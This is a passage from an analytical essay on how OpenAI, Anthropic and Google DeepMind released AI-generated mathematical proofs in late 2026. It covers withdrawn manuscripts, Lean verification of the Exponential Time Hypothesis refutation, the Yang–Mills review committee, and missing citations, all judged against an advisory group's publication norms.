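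Even Aaronson, who was following events closely, wrote that OpenAI had released the results "on the recommendation of its advisory group" and named Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. He was partly right, since AGMAI had recommended releasing results quickly. But "its" makes an independent group sound like part of the company, and the sentence, which benefited OpenAI, also suggests that Gowers and Witten approved this particular release, including its citations and its host.

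AHM gained something similar from Terence Tao. On 7 October he posted AHM's statement on his blog, clearly labelled as a guest post, and 金融界 put his name in its headline next to the call to stop working with OpenAI. Tao may well sympathize with the call, but he did not sign AHM's statement, and the Fields Medallists' statement that he did sign had not included a call for a boycott.

Advisers can do little about this kind of misreading. They can publish their own terms, as AGMAI did, but far fewer people will read an advisory group's website than a post by OpenAI.

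### The withdrawn manuscripts

Most of the experts who commented in October wanted to know whether the theorems were true and were not judging whether OpenAI had followed any recommendations.

Less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three was about Weil classes, geometric objects that mathematicians use as a test case for the Hodge conjecture. The three were presumably among the majority of manuscripts without a complete Lean proof, since such a proof would have exposed the wrong sign.

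OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. According to 金融界, the changes included repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and fixing one outdated citation. A spokesperson told reporters that the company welcomed scrutiny, tried to fix mistakes promptly and withdrew papers it could not repair. The spokesperson described the process as iterative, as with other research manuscripts.

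The comparison with other manuscripts is partly fair, since Leech and colleagues regard repairs on this scale as normal for mathematics at the frontier. But someone who posts an ordinary preprint has usually understood its argument first. Outside readers may have been the first people to try to understand the arguments in these papers.

The 17 affected manuscripts are about 2.4% of the 722, but this figure can't be treated as an error rate because hardly anyone had read the rest. Aaronson wrote on 7 October that no human seemed to have understood "just about any" of the proofs. Constantin reported that a mathematician who had worked on Navier–Stokes doubted that all the results had been properly checked. OpenAI did not claim that they had been, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* describes the manuscripts as "at different stages of verification".

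The withdrawals reflect badly on the correctness of OpenAI's papers, but OpenAI handled them in line with AGMAI's request for a public record of changes to each paper. It attached an explanation of the flaw to every withdrawn manuscript.

### A proof that only a machine could follow

The paper on the Unique Games Conjecture came with a Lean proof, which is why Aaronson was "pretty sure" that it was right. But Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent much of her career working towards a proof of the conjecture, found the paper almost unreadable. Aaronson, who is married to her, published the messages she sent him on the first evening.

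Moshkovitz wrote that the paper seemed like the work of somebody on psychedelics. It mentioned earlier papers without explaining how their methods could apply when known results appeared to rule them out. She found many of the citations irrelevant or confusing. The proof rests on a bizarre new code, a way of encoding answers so that a simple test can detect wrong ones. She could not find a clear statement of how reliably the test accepts a correct encoding (its completeness) and how rarely it accepts something far from one (its soundness). She asked GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, and it put the answer together from claims scattered across the paper.

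Her messages are first impressions of a single paper, and she has a great deal invested in the problem. They are still the most direct evidence of how far OpenAI met AGMAI's norms on exposition and citation. AGMAI had asked only for the best that a laboratory's models could do. But if an existing model could assemble the missing statement when a reader asked for it, OpenAI could have asked a model for it before publishing.

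Moshkovitz still thought there was a lot to learn from the work, and that a more natural proof might exist. Wilton looked quickly at papers in his own field, and their quality seemed to vary wildly, so the Unique Games paper may be worse than average.

Published reactions on credit were calmer than in August. Roman Sauer wrote in the Proofs and Prompts collection that OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems used one of his favourite techniques, which replaces one kind of geometric space with another from a different field. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert later helped to extend. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and did not complain about attribution. AGMAI's norm would require both manuscripts to cite the earlier papers, and anyone can check whether they do.

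### Importance, and what later work confirmed

Many mathematicians reacted to the list of results before reading the proofs. Xiaolei Wu looked at the section on group theory and saw "almost all the major open problems in my field". Tim Santens had thought of the theorem on the zeta function as "complete science fiction". Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers, said that a human who had produced one of the proofs would have won an "instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). These are judgments of how important the results are, assuming the proofs are correct, and have no bearing on whether OpenAI released them properly.

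The importance of a result can also be hard for outsiders to see. *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, by Harvey and van der Hoeven, showed how to multiply two n-digit binary numbers in about n log n steps, which confirmed a conjecture from 1971. In an October note on OpenAI's proposed algorithm, Harvey wrote that this bound was widely believed to be the best possible. The new algorithm improves on it by replacing log n with log n raised to a power just below 1, which Aaronson put at 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". Ignoring constant factors, that would halve the running time only for numbers so long that log n itself had about three trillion digits. The result has no practical use, but it shows that n log n is not the best possible bound.

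The theorem on the zeta function held up. On 20 November, Aaronson (2026) listed it in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* as something AI had already proved. That day's news was that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean. The generalized hypothesis implies OpenAI's theorem, so the new proof confirms that theorem independently of OpenAI's own proof. It also superseded the most celebrated result in the release within seven weeks, before most mathematicians could have worked through OpenAI's argument.

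### Critics with other standards

Some critics judged OpenAI's conduct without using AGMAI's list. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, wrote on 7 October that OpenAI's account of its methods "would never pass peer review". He wanted to know about the model's architecture and training, and whether it had found the proofs in a single attempt or by repeated checking in Lean. Without these details, he argued, nobody could tell whether the model's ability extended beyond mathematics.

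Marcus's objection applies to OpenAI's claims about its model, not to the theorems. AGMAI's recommendations cover part of what he wanted, but not details of architecture or training, so OpenAI could have followed them completely without addressing much of his complaint.

Marcus also wrote that "we know nothing about the failure rate", and Wilton complained that OpenAI had not shared it. Both missed the number of attempted problems, about 4,000, which was in the repository. The mistake is understandable, because OpenAI said in its announcement that it was publishing such statistics but did not give the number there. Wilton was more justified in asking how the company had selected the problems.

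Wilton also objected that OpenAI named no authors and did not submit the papers to journals. Naming authors and submitting to journals are traditional norms, but AGMAI requires neither for papers that nobody yet understands, so these two objections apply to AGMAI's recommendations as much as to OpenAI.

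## Releases on experts' advice, by the company alone, and through a named mathematician

On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts at once. On 26 October it announced only three results, one each in harmonic analysis, complexity theory and quantum field theory, and tried a different way of releasing them. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". It had asked outside experts to act as shepherds by organizing groups of researchers to understand the results.

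Calling a manuscript "raw research data" is modest, but it also lowers expectations. Readers don't expect careful citations or a friendly introduction in raw data, and AGMAI had asked for both when a laboratory first releases a paper. The comparison with laboratory science is also loose, because the raw data behind an AI proof would be the prompts and the full record of the model's attempts. People or models write the manuscript afterwards.

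By OpenAI's account, the shepherds advised three release strategies. In complexity theory, OpenAI immediately published the paper and a Lean proof, and the shepherds invited the whole field to examine them. In quantum field theory, a committee of five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the proof. Pearl (2026) reported in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that the work in harmonic analysis also went to shepherds for completion.

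### Local smoothing and the Kakeya conjecture

The result in harmonic analysis concerns the local smoothing conjecture. A wave can focus sharply at one moment, as light does behind a lens. The conjecture is roughly that it cannot stay focused, so a wave averaged over a short period is smoother than it may be at its worst moment. Pearl reported that OpenAI's proof covers all dimensions and also resolves the Kakeya conjecture.

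A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but the conjecture is that it must still have the same dimension as the space around it. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved this for three dimensions in 2025.

Mathematicians had known for decades that local smoothing in all dimensions would imply the Kakeya conjecture. Anyone who accepts OpenAI's proof of local smoothing can therefore derive Kakeya using published human work, and a group looking for mistakes can concentrate on the local smoothing proof. The people who proved the implication share credit for the Kakeya result, so an obvious check is whether OpenAI cites their papers.

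### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the 3-SAT problem, a computer receives conditions on n true-or-false variables, with three variables in each condition, and has to decide whether any assignment satisfies them all. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that, for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. If c were 0.1, ten extra variables would double this minimum.

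OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose exponent is proportional to n·log log n/√(log n). Divided by n, this is log log n/√(log n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. It therefore eventually falls below any positive constant c, so the hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow explains the limits of the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, for example, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

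By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume the hypothesis or a stronger version of it. Their conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow points out, but the papers no longer support them, and somebody has to work out which ones can be supported in another way. This is work for the whole field, which is a good reason to involve people from that field early.

OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT, who brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) cites the magazine Science as reporting that the three signed no confidentiality agreement and took no payment. Science also reported that OpenAI's first version of the paper was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. The model had found the algorithm on 16 October, so the rewrite took up more or less all the time before the announcement.

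OpenAI had promised on 6 October to improve the exposition in future releases, and it made a real effort to do so with this paper. Fortnow still advised readers who wanted to understand the proof to start with a simpler one by Ryan O'Donnell of Carnegie Mellon, which appeared within two days.

Szeider, an outsider, also used the parameters in the paper to calculate a number that OpenAI had left out, the input size at which the algorithm stops simply trying every assignment (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*). The version that attains the stated running time does so only when there are at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any input that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm is an exhaustive search. This does not affect the theorem, which concerns what happens as n grows without limit, but a reader of the headlines might have expected faster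 software.

### Who decided to publish

In their *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, addressed to theoretical computer scientists, the three reviewers wrote that OpenAI had informed them of the claimed refutation and planned to release the supporting documents, and that their names might appear in connection with the release. OpenAI had apparently already decided to publish, rather than leaving that decision to the outside experts. The experts could influence how it published and tell their colleagues where they stood. When they opened the public examination, they warned that nobody should take their involvement "as certification of the claim".

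If a company gave experts it chose the final say, it could no longer rush out a result for a product launch against their wishes. But outsiders would find its conduct harder to judge, because shepherds' advice, unlike the September recommendations, varies by field and may be private. Even if the company truthfully reported that it had followed the advice, nobody could check this unless the experts published what they had advised.

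The company would also still choose the expert, so it could find one who favours quick publication and never mention another who wanted to wait. AGMAI's third principle is that laboratories should not direct the work of understanding their results, and choosing who leads that work is a way of directing it.

This worry is weaker for the Exponential Time Hypothesis than for most problems. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the hypothesis, so almost anyone in the field would have wanted them involved, and it was Williams who brought them in. They had signed nothing, so they could publish their own account of what OpenAI had told them. With a less famous problem, there might be no obvious experts to consult, and only the company would know whom it had considered and not chosen.

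OpenAI's decision to publish the files probably did more for understanding than its choice of reviewers. O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had both posted simpler proofs by 28 October. A month later, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. By then the three reviewers had issued no report, according to Novaknown. They had proposed an online meeting before the end of the year and were asking colleagues about its format. A conference might follow in 2027.

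Impagliazzo told Science that he did not regard the result as "100% certain", and Novaknown concluded that no person had confirmed either company's proof. But the case against the hypothesis no longer depends on anyone checking the original manuscripts, because Lean has accepted formal proofs and people can read the shorter arguments. The shepherds' remaining job is to help the field absorb the result, which will take longer than a month.

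### Anthropic's parallel release

Anthropic announced the same result on the same day, without appointing outside reviewers. Its paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), credits an internal research version of Claude.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Date the model found the algorithm | 16 October | 16 October |
| Human work on the paper | A team spent ten days rewriting it | Researchers worked with Claude on the presentation |
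| Computation | No figure in Novaknown's comparison | 14 million output tokens |
| What Lean verified | A slightly slower running time than the paper's | The paper's main theorem |
| Who compared the Lean statement with the claim | OpenAI named nobody; Szeider checked it afterwards | AI models |
| Where the paper is | OpenAI's GitHub repository | Hexagon, a preprint site, and Anthropic's GitHub repository |
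| Outside reviewers | Williams, Impagliazzo and Paturi | None |

The papers also state the same running time. Rumours had prompted OpenAI to start work on Navier–Stokes in September, so readers may wonder how two laboratories reached the same bound on the same day. Similar models working on the same famous problem could well find similar algorithms. Anthropic describes the results as independent and concurrent, but outsiders have only the companies' word for that. AGMAI had asked laboratories to explain how they came to use AI on each problem. Anthropic's short provenance statement explains how it obtained the result, but not how it came to use AI on this problem.

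#### Prompts, human input and cost

Anthropic wrote that its model found the core algorithm with "no human input". Somebody had to give the model the problem, so this presumably means that nobody offered hints. The prompt would show whether that is true, but Anthropic does not include it in the provenance statement. A request to find a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, rather than to prove or refute the hypothesis, would have given away that the hypothesis was false.

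Anthropic's figure of 14 million output tokens is more useful than the average that OpenAI gave for its 6 October results, because it applies to one theorem. OpenAI's agents had used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, over 9,000 times as many. Anthropic does not say whether its figure includes unsuccessful attempts on the same problem.

#### Earlier work

Anthropic's paper has 92 references, including several papers by Impagliazzo and Paturi and some on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. A long bibliography doesn't guarantee proper credit, since a paper can list a source without explaining how it used that source.

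However, the parallel releases give specialists an unusual way to check citations without access to either company's records. They can compare the bibliographies of two proofs of nearly the same theorem and ask about any important source that only one company cites. If both proofs use an idea but only one company credits its origin, the other could hardly claim that the source was too obscure for a model to find.

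#### The formal proofs

Both companies told Science that Lean had formally verified their results. OpenAI's claim is true of its refutation but not of the running time in its paper, because the exponent in its Lean theorem has an extra factor of log log n. For example, if log n, in base 2, is 1,048,576, then log log n is 20 and √(log n) is 1,024. Ignoring constant factors, the exponent in the paper is then 20/1,024 of n, or about 2% of it, while the exponent in the Lean theorem is 400/1,024 of n, or about 39%. Both fractions shrink to zero as n grows, so either is enough to refute the hypothesis. OpenAI noted the difference in the document that accompanies its Lean files.

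Anthropic's Lean proof covers its main theorem. The company disclosed that AI models wrote the proof and that other copies of the same models reviewed it. Novaknown's headline about this sounds worse than the facts, because Lean's kernel, not a copy of Claude, checked the proof. The copies compared the formal theorem with the printed one, and they could have missed a mismatch if they shared a misunderstanding with the model that wrote the formal theorem.

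Anthropic acknowledged that it knew of no person who had made this comparison, and kept the file with the formal statement short so that a reader could make it. Totó Busnello, a volunteer, read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers. Szeider examined OpenAI's statement and found that it expresses the intended result for the weaker bound.

Outsiders also found a gap in both releases. The formal proofs count steps on an abstract machine, whereas the papers give running times for a model of an ordinary computer. On 26 October, Carlos Toledo, who replicates such proofs with tools that Claude helped to write, pointed out that the argument connecting the two was informal. On 6 November he reported checks that closed the gap for both companies, though parts of that argument remain in prose. The gap was never much of a threat to the result, because moving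 between the standard machine models at worst raises a running time to a fixed power, and 3-SAT would still be solvable in subexponential time.

#### Hosting and labels

Anthropic came closer than OpenAI to meeting AGMAI's request for a scholarly repository. Hexagon gives each paper a number and keeps a history of the paper's versions. Hexagon would fully meet the request only if no AI laboratory controls it and its paper numbers keep working for decades.

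The page for Anthropic's paper also carries the labels "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts" above the abstract. The second label puts the paper on AGMAI's route for results that nobody fully understands. It is also a good idea in its own right, because readers learn from it before opening the paper that no person vouches for all of the work. That is hard to tell from a polished manuscript with a company's name at the top.

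### DeepMind and Carlo Pagano

Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Carlo Pagano posted two number theory papers on GitHub on 2 and 3 December. Cogentic, a system of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, generated the arguments.

Ordinary whole numbers break down into primes in only one way. This can fail in some larger number systems, such as the imaginary quadratic fields, which include the square root of a negative number. The class group measures how badly it fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of class groups. The longer of the two papers proves one of their predictions, that the class groups of imaginary quadratic fields have, on average, exactly two elements whose fifth power is the identity. The identity is always one of these elements,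 and their number is always a power of five. If three quarters of the fields had one such element and the rest had five, for example, the average would be two.

Mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for third powers in 1971. They had not even shown that the average for fifth powers was finite, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). The companion paper shows, among other things, that 3 divides the size of the class group for a positive proportion of quadratic fields.

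#### Does a human understand the proof?

Pagano, an assistant professor at Concordia University and a visiting researcher at DeepMind, was the only human collaborator. AGMAI's route for papers with a responsible mathematician is open even to full-time employees, so his link with the company does not rule it out, but he must fully understand the work.

He is a plausible candidate. A number theorist who guided the agents would need to follow the strategy to know where to send them next. But he could follow it without understanding every step of a 191-page proof that he did not write, and his name on the paper does not show whether he understands it that fully. Seminars and a journal's referees could test this. The papers had been public for only three days by 5 December, so it is too early to hold the lack of either against him. Of the three releases, this one is the closest to AGMAI's first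 route, though nobody outside can yet say that it qualifies.

The answer affects what DeepMind should disclose, because AGMAI asks for prompts and costs only when nobody understands the proof.

DeepMind's system had also produced papers with no mathematician involved. 杨 (2026) reported in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* that Google uploaded six of them, totalling 274 pages, to GitHub on 25 November. One gives the first improvement since 1992 in the proven running time for factoring large numbers by a randomized method, though it doesn't make factoring faster in practice. Another improves the approximation of Nash equilibria, the stable outcomes of a game. According to Google's repository notes, the system worked from the problem statements alone. Unless somebody has since studied the proofs, these six papers belong on AGMAI's second route, which has a longer list of disclosures.

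Google published no press release or official blog post about the six papers, and its repository carried the standard notice that it was not an official Google product. AGMAI had asked laboratories not to use theorems to market their models. The upload was more in keeping with that request than either company's announcement about the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

#### The missing Lean files

Cogentic also wrote Lean proofs of the main theorems in both December papers, with no added assumptions, according to 新智元. But Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) pointed out that DeepMind had not released the code, so outsiders could not rerun the check. Specialists can still check the work by reading the papers, so Faisal's claim that nobody outside the company could check it yet is too strong. Reading them would take months, however, and specialists could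 confirm the formal theorem much faster with the code.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published their Lean files for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and volunteers found and closed a gap within two weeks. Nobody can check DeepMind's proof this way until DeepMind uploads the code.

#### Whether the other companies accepted the recommendations

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have publicly accepted the September recommendations. Anthropic does not mention AGMAI in its paper's abstract or provenance statement, and press reports on DeepMind's papers describe no such commitment. AGMAI meant its advice for both companies as well as for OpenAI, so readers can still judge these releases against it. But unless the two companies have accepted the advice elsewhere, leaving a prompt or Lean file unpublished departs from AGMAI's standard without breaking a commitment.

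## The Yang–Mills committee

The third result OpenAI announced on 26 October was in quantum field theory. The company gave its files to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by David Gross, rather than publishing the proof itself. The committee kept the files private while checking them. It had more say over a release than AGMAI or the reviewers of the Exponential Time Hypothesis proof, and its members later publicly criticized the company's theorem and citations.

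### What the model proved

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that now describes every fundamental force except gravity. Electromagnetism is the simplest case, and its force carriers, photons, do not act on each other directly. In more complicated cases the force carriers do interact directly. Gluons, for example, bind quarks into protons but also pull on other gluons. Pure Yang–Mills theory includes only the force carriers, without quarks or any other matter.

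Physicists have calculated with these theories for decades. *Yang-Mills Exists*, a post on a physicist's blog (4gravitons, 2026), explains that they relied on well-tested approximations and simulations. Nobody had stated the exact quantum theory as a set of axioms and proved that the axioms made sense, so nobody knew whether the theory existed in the mathematical sense.

OpenAI's model started from a lattice, according to the Russian technology site SecurityLab (2026), in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*. In the usual version of this method, a grid of points inside a finite box replaces spacetime. Each edge of the grid carries an N × N matrix from a group such as SU(3), which describes the strong force. Multiplying the four matrices around a small square gives a matrix U for that square, and each arrangement of matrices on the whole grid then gets a weight proportional to

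exp(−β Σ (1 − Re tr U / N)),

where the sum runs over all the squares. The weight is largest when every U is the identity matrix, and β sets how quickly it falls off as the squares depart from that. On a finite grid, the average of any quantity under these weights is an ordinary integral, though an enormous one, so the theory certainly exists there. The hard part is to shrink the spacing of the grid to zero, increasing β along the way, and to prove that the averages approach a sensible limit. Earlier attempts had run into serious difficulties at this step. The box also has to grow until it fills all of space and time.

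The committee found that the model had proved what was needed for the pure theory in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. The proof establishes that at least one such theory exists, but not that the limit is unique as the box grows to infinite size, so different ways of enlarging the box might lead to different theories.

The model also did not prove the mass gap, which is the other half of the million-dollar Millennium problem. A theory has a mass gap if creating any disturbance in the vacuum takes at least a certain amount of energy, greater than zero. Yang and Mills faced a related puzzle in 1954, when their equations seemed to predict a charged particle with no mass, which nobody had ever seen. *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (DoNews, 2026) recounts that Wolfgang Pauli had reached similar equations earlier and decided not to publish them for that reason. Yang and Mills published anyway,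 partly because they thought the theory was beautiful.

Experiments and computer simulations indicate that the mass gap exists. The question also concerns ordinary matter. Antipov (2026) points out in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* that the quarks' own masses account for surprisingly little of the mass of a human body. Most of it comes from the motion and interaction of particles, including gluons, which have no rest mass.

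### Five reviewers and their powers

OpenAI took its proof to Gross, a permanent member of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara. He won a Nobel Prize for discovering that the force weakens at short distances in theories like that of the strong interaction. Gross then put together the rest of the committee: Michael R. Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor R. Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

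According to 4gravitons, OpenAI pretty clearly went to Gross to get approval from someone many physicists consider a pillar of their field. Gross is not known for rigorous constructions of this kind, but Jaffe, who was also on the committee, is a major figure in that work. Jaffe wrote the official description of the prize problem, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, with Edward Witten, who is now one of AGMAI's nine members. Douglas has followed progress on the problem for 20 years, while Klebanov and Nekrasov are mathematically strong physicists with less direct connection to it.

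The members had to assess more than the result they eventually accepted. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory as a subproblem. The full claim covered quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks to the theory of gluons, and "completions" of the Standard Model, which describes all known particles and every force except gravity.

According to DoNews, OpenAI wanted its shepherds in all three fields to understand the proof, verify it, write an explanation, check which earlier work it cited, and decide how to make the material public. The last task mattered most in this case. SecurityLab reports that OpenAI let the physicists decide when to make the proof public, whereas for the Exponential Time Hypothesis it had apparently decided to publish before the reviewers had a say.

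That power was limited, since OpenAI presumably kept a copy of its files and could have posted them at any time unless it had promised the committee otherwise. OpenAI and the committee therefore shared responsibility for the wait, although most of the complaints went to the committee.

### From the announcement to the files

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What outsiders could read |
|---|---|---|
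| September | The model wrote a first proof, by OpenAI's account | Nothing |
| 26 October | OpenAI announced the result, with a Lean proof complete | The announcement |
| Late October | First statement: the committee would check the files before distributing them | No proof files |
| 3 November | Second statement: the committee hoped to release the Lean proof the following week | No proof files |
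| 10 November | The committee put the proof on GitHub | The proof, with part still missing |
| By 12 November | Third statement: the committee accepted the existence proof for the pure theory | The same files and the verdict |
| 25 November | Fourth statement: the committee released everything else it held | All the material OpenAI had sent |

The second statement is the clearest account of what the members were checking. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean files with those standard in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the informal, written one. They did not need to confirm each step of the formal proof, because Lean does that.

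The committee published a list of its rules and procedures with this statement. It also promised in the statement to issue periodic updates and to announce any release of AI-produced material a full day in advance. The advance notice meant that no favoured group would learn of a release first. A day's notice is a modest promise, but anyone can check whether the committee kept it by comparing dates, which is not true of most of the commitments OpenAI made that autumn.

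The members kept their word on the first occasion. *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026) reports that on Monday 9 November they announced that the proof would go up on GitHub the next day. They also met their own target of releasing it that week.

A part was still missing, most likely the written proof. A few days before, Lausson (2026) had reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the Lean version would come first and "the 1,147 pages" later. Divided among five people, that is about 230 pages each, so it made sense to begin with the Lean version, which leaves far less for a person to read.

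### A valid proof of a theorem that was too weak

Douglas and colleagues wrote in their fourth statement that the hard question for a problem like Yang–Mills is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI had offered a particular Lean theorem as the test of its claim. Lean accepted the proof, but the committee found that the theorem was "initially a bit too weak" to establish that the object the model had built was Yang–Mills theory. The members had to write stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

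It may seem odd that a proof of a weak theorem can pass a stronger test. A small example shows how. Suppose a company announces that it has found a prime number greater than 100, and publishes this as its formal proof:

`theorem found : ∃ n : ℕ, 100 < n := ⟨101, by norm_num⟩`

The part before `:=` is the theorem, which states only that some whole number is greater than 100. The part after it is the proof, which gives 101 as an example and has Lean do the arithmetic. Lean accepts this proof but would also have accepted 102, which isn't prime, so the theorem doesn't support the announcement. But a reader who opens the proof can see that the company used 101 and can check that it is prime. The company had found what it announced, but its theorem didn't state that the number was prime.

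In quantum field theory the properties are much harder to state. A theorem that established only the existence of a consistent quantum theory with the right symmetries in four dimensions would be far too weak, because a free field would satisfy it. Particles in a free field never affect each other, and mathematicians have known how to construct one for decades. A proper test would need to tie the theory to the Yang–Mills equations, perhaps by checking whether its force weakens at short distances at the rate Gross's discovery predicts.

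The free field is an extreme case, and the committee's "a bit" suggests that OpenAI's theorem fell short by much less. The members do not say in the fourth statement which property was missing.

The episode shows a limit of AGMAI's recommendations on formalization. Comparator, the checking tool AGMAI had in mind, would have confirmed OpenAI's weak theorem. An expert could have found the weakness sooner by reading the accompanying short challenge file, but the expert would still have been needed. OpenAI could have followed the recommendations fully, truthfully reported that Lean had verified its proof, and still not have established what it announced.

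It also matters who wrote the formal statement of the theorem. A company that writes the statement for its own claim may choose one that is too weak without being dishonest, because its staff may not know which of several similar definitions a specialist would insist on. OpenAI's Lean theorem on the Exponential Time Hypothesis was also weaker than its paper, but in that case the company said so, and the weaker version was enough.

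#### How far the verdict reaches

The committee's tests are stronger than OpenAI's, but they are also a human choice, and other specialists could ask for more. Before the announcement, the blogger at 4gravitons had not expected AI to settle this problem soon, because it seemed partly a social one. To an outsider, the field seemed full of assumptions and objections, and one person might be convinced of having solved the problem while another found the solution totally unsatisfactory. People rarely argue over what a conjecture about whole numbers means, but they have to agree on what this problem means before a proof can settle it.

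The five committee members were respected, but they could not create that agreement by issuing a statement. They probably helped most by turning a vague question into definite tests that others can accept or dispute.

SecurityLab reports that the members used OpenAI's Astra model to study the code and acknowledged that they still did not fully understand the proof. This doesn't weaken the formal check, because Lean applies the same rules whoever is reading. It could matter for the comparison between the definitions and the physics if a member relied on Astra to explain a definition, because a model from the same company may make the same errors as the one that wrote the proof. Reading the definitions unaided, which the members were unusually well qualified to do, would reduce that risk, as would also asking another company's model.

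The committee concluded that the theorem is true and means roughly what OpenAI said it meant. Nobody yet understands the proof well enough to teach it. Under AGMAI's scheme, the result is one for which a laboratory owes extra disclosure and financial support.

### Missing credit

The members also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction rests on. They do not name that work in the fourth statement. Specialists will think first of Tadeusz Bałaban, who spent much of the 1980s trying to control the lattice version of the theory as the spacing shrinks, but identifying the work as his is only a guess based on the method.

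The committee's finding carries more weight than most of the August complaints about citations. Stephen Miller had been objecting on behalf of his own paper, while the committee was reviewing a proof at OpenAI's request and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

On 6 October OpenAI had committed to improving citations in future releases. The Yang–Mills announcement came 20 days later, and by the committee's account the material behind it still lacked proper credit. OpenAI could argue that the citations were unfinished because the process was still under way, since it had described its manuscripts as raw research data and had asked the shepherds to check the sources.

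That defence depends on an arrangement AGMAI had advised against. AGMAI wanted the laboratory to do this search itself before the first release, but OpenAI handed part of it to five unusually senior researchers. Their check was more expert than a model's could have been, but the earlier work went unmentioned until the committee noticed the omission.

The committee could report the fault but could not correct it. On 25 November it still described the credit as missing, and it released the remaining files unchanged.

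### The argument over withholding

The wait frustrated mathematicians from the start, and by early November Lausson was calling the proof "secret" and saying the committee was under pressure to release it. SecurityLab reports that some mathematicians objected to the closed procedure because it hindered independent checking. People outside the committee could read the claim that OpenAI had solved half of a Millennium problem, but they could not test it.

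The wait was especially awkward for rivals. Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic employee involved in the Navier–Stokes dispute, had been working on the same problem with AI tools and had put their unfinished work online. According to OpenAI's timeline, its own result came first. But according to 4gravitons, the company had published little more than that rough timeline, so outsiders had to trust its claim to priority. A laboratory that wants to keep a proof private can instead publish a hash, a short string computed from the file, on the day it finishes. Once the file is public, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the file existed on that date.

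The committee defended the principle of a hold but accepted that there were good arguments on both sides. OpenAI had brought it an important claim that the members had "neither expected nor solicited", and they thought they had a responsibility to check it before passing it on. They also wanted a policy they could apply to anyone. Their findings strengthened their view. They argued that if a submission's theorem is too weak and the submission omits its sources, there is a good case for holding it for a "short, fixed period" and releasing it with an account of what it does and does not establish.

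#### The comparison with arXiv

The members pointed out that arXiv already holds submissions for a few days while its moderators review them, and that the committee's questions were harder and needed more time.

This comparison has two weaknesses. First, arXiv's moderators do not referee papers, so readers must judge whether the results are correct. Second, if harder questions justified a longer hold, the hardest proofs would stay private longest, even though they benefit most from outside readers.

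The other difference is that people don't normally hear about a paper while arXiv is holding it. OpenAI announced its result on 26 October, 15 days before anyone outside the committee could open the proof. If the point of a hold is to keep people from misunderstanding what a proof establishes, it has to begin before the announcement. By November the result had been widely reported, and the hold only kept people from checking it.

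The committee's findings also show that its review was valuable, but not that the review had to come before publication. OpenAI released its files on the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the day it announced the result, and a volunteer had found and closed a gap in them by 6 November, when the Yang–Mills files were still private. Yang–Mills is harder to check because few people know enough of both the mathematics and the physics, so open files might have gone unread for weeks. But the five members could have published the files on the first day, with a warning, and done the same checks.

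The best argument for a hold is probably that it can protect the credit due to earlier authors. Once a manuscript with missing citations is public, people start learning the ideas from it and citing it, and the earlier authors may never regain that credit. Correcting the manuscript before release would prevent this, but in this case the hold did not lead to a correction.

#### Why the committee gave way

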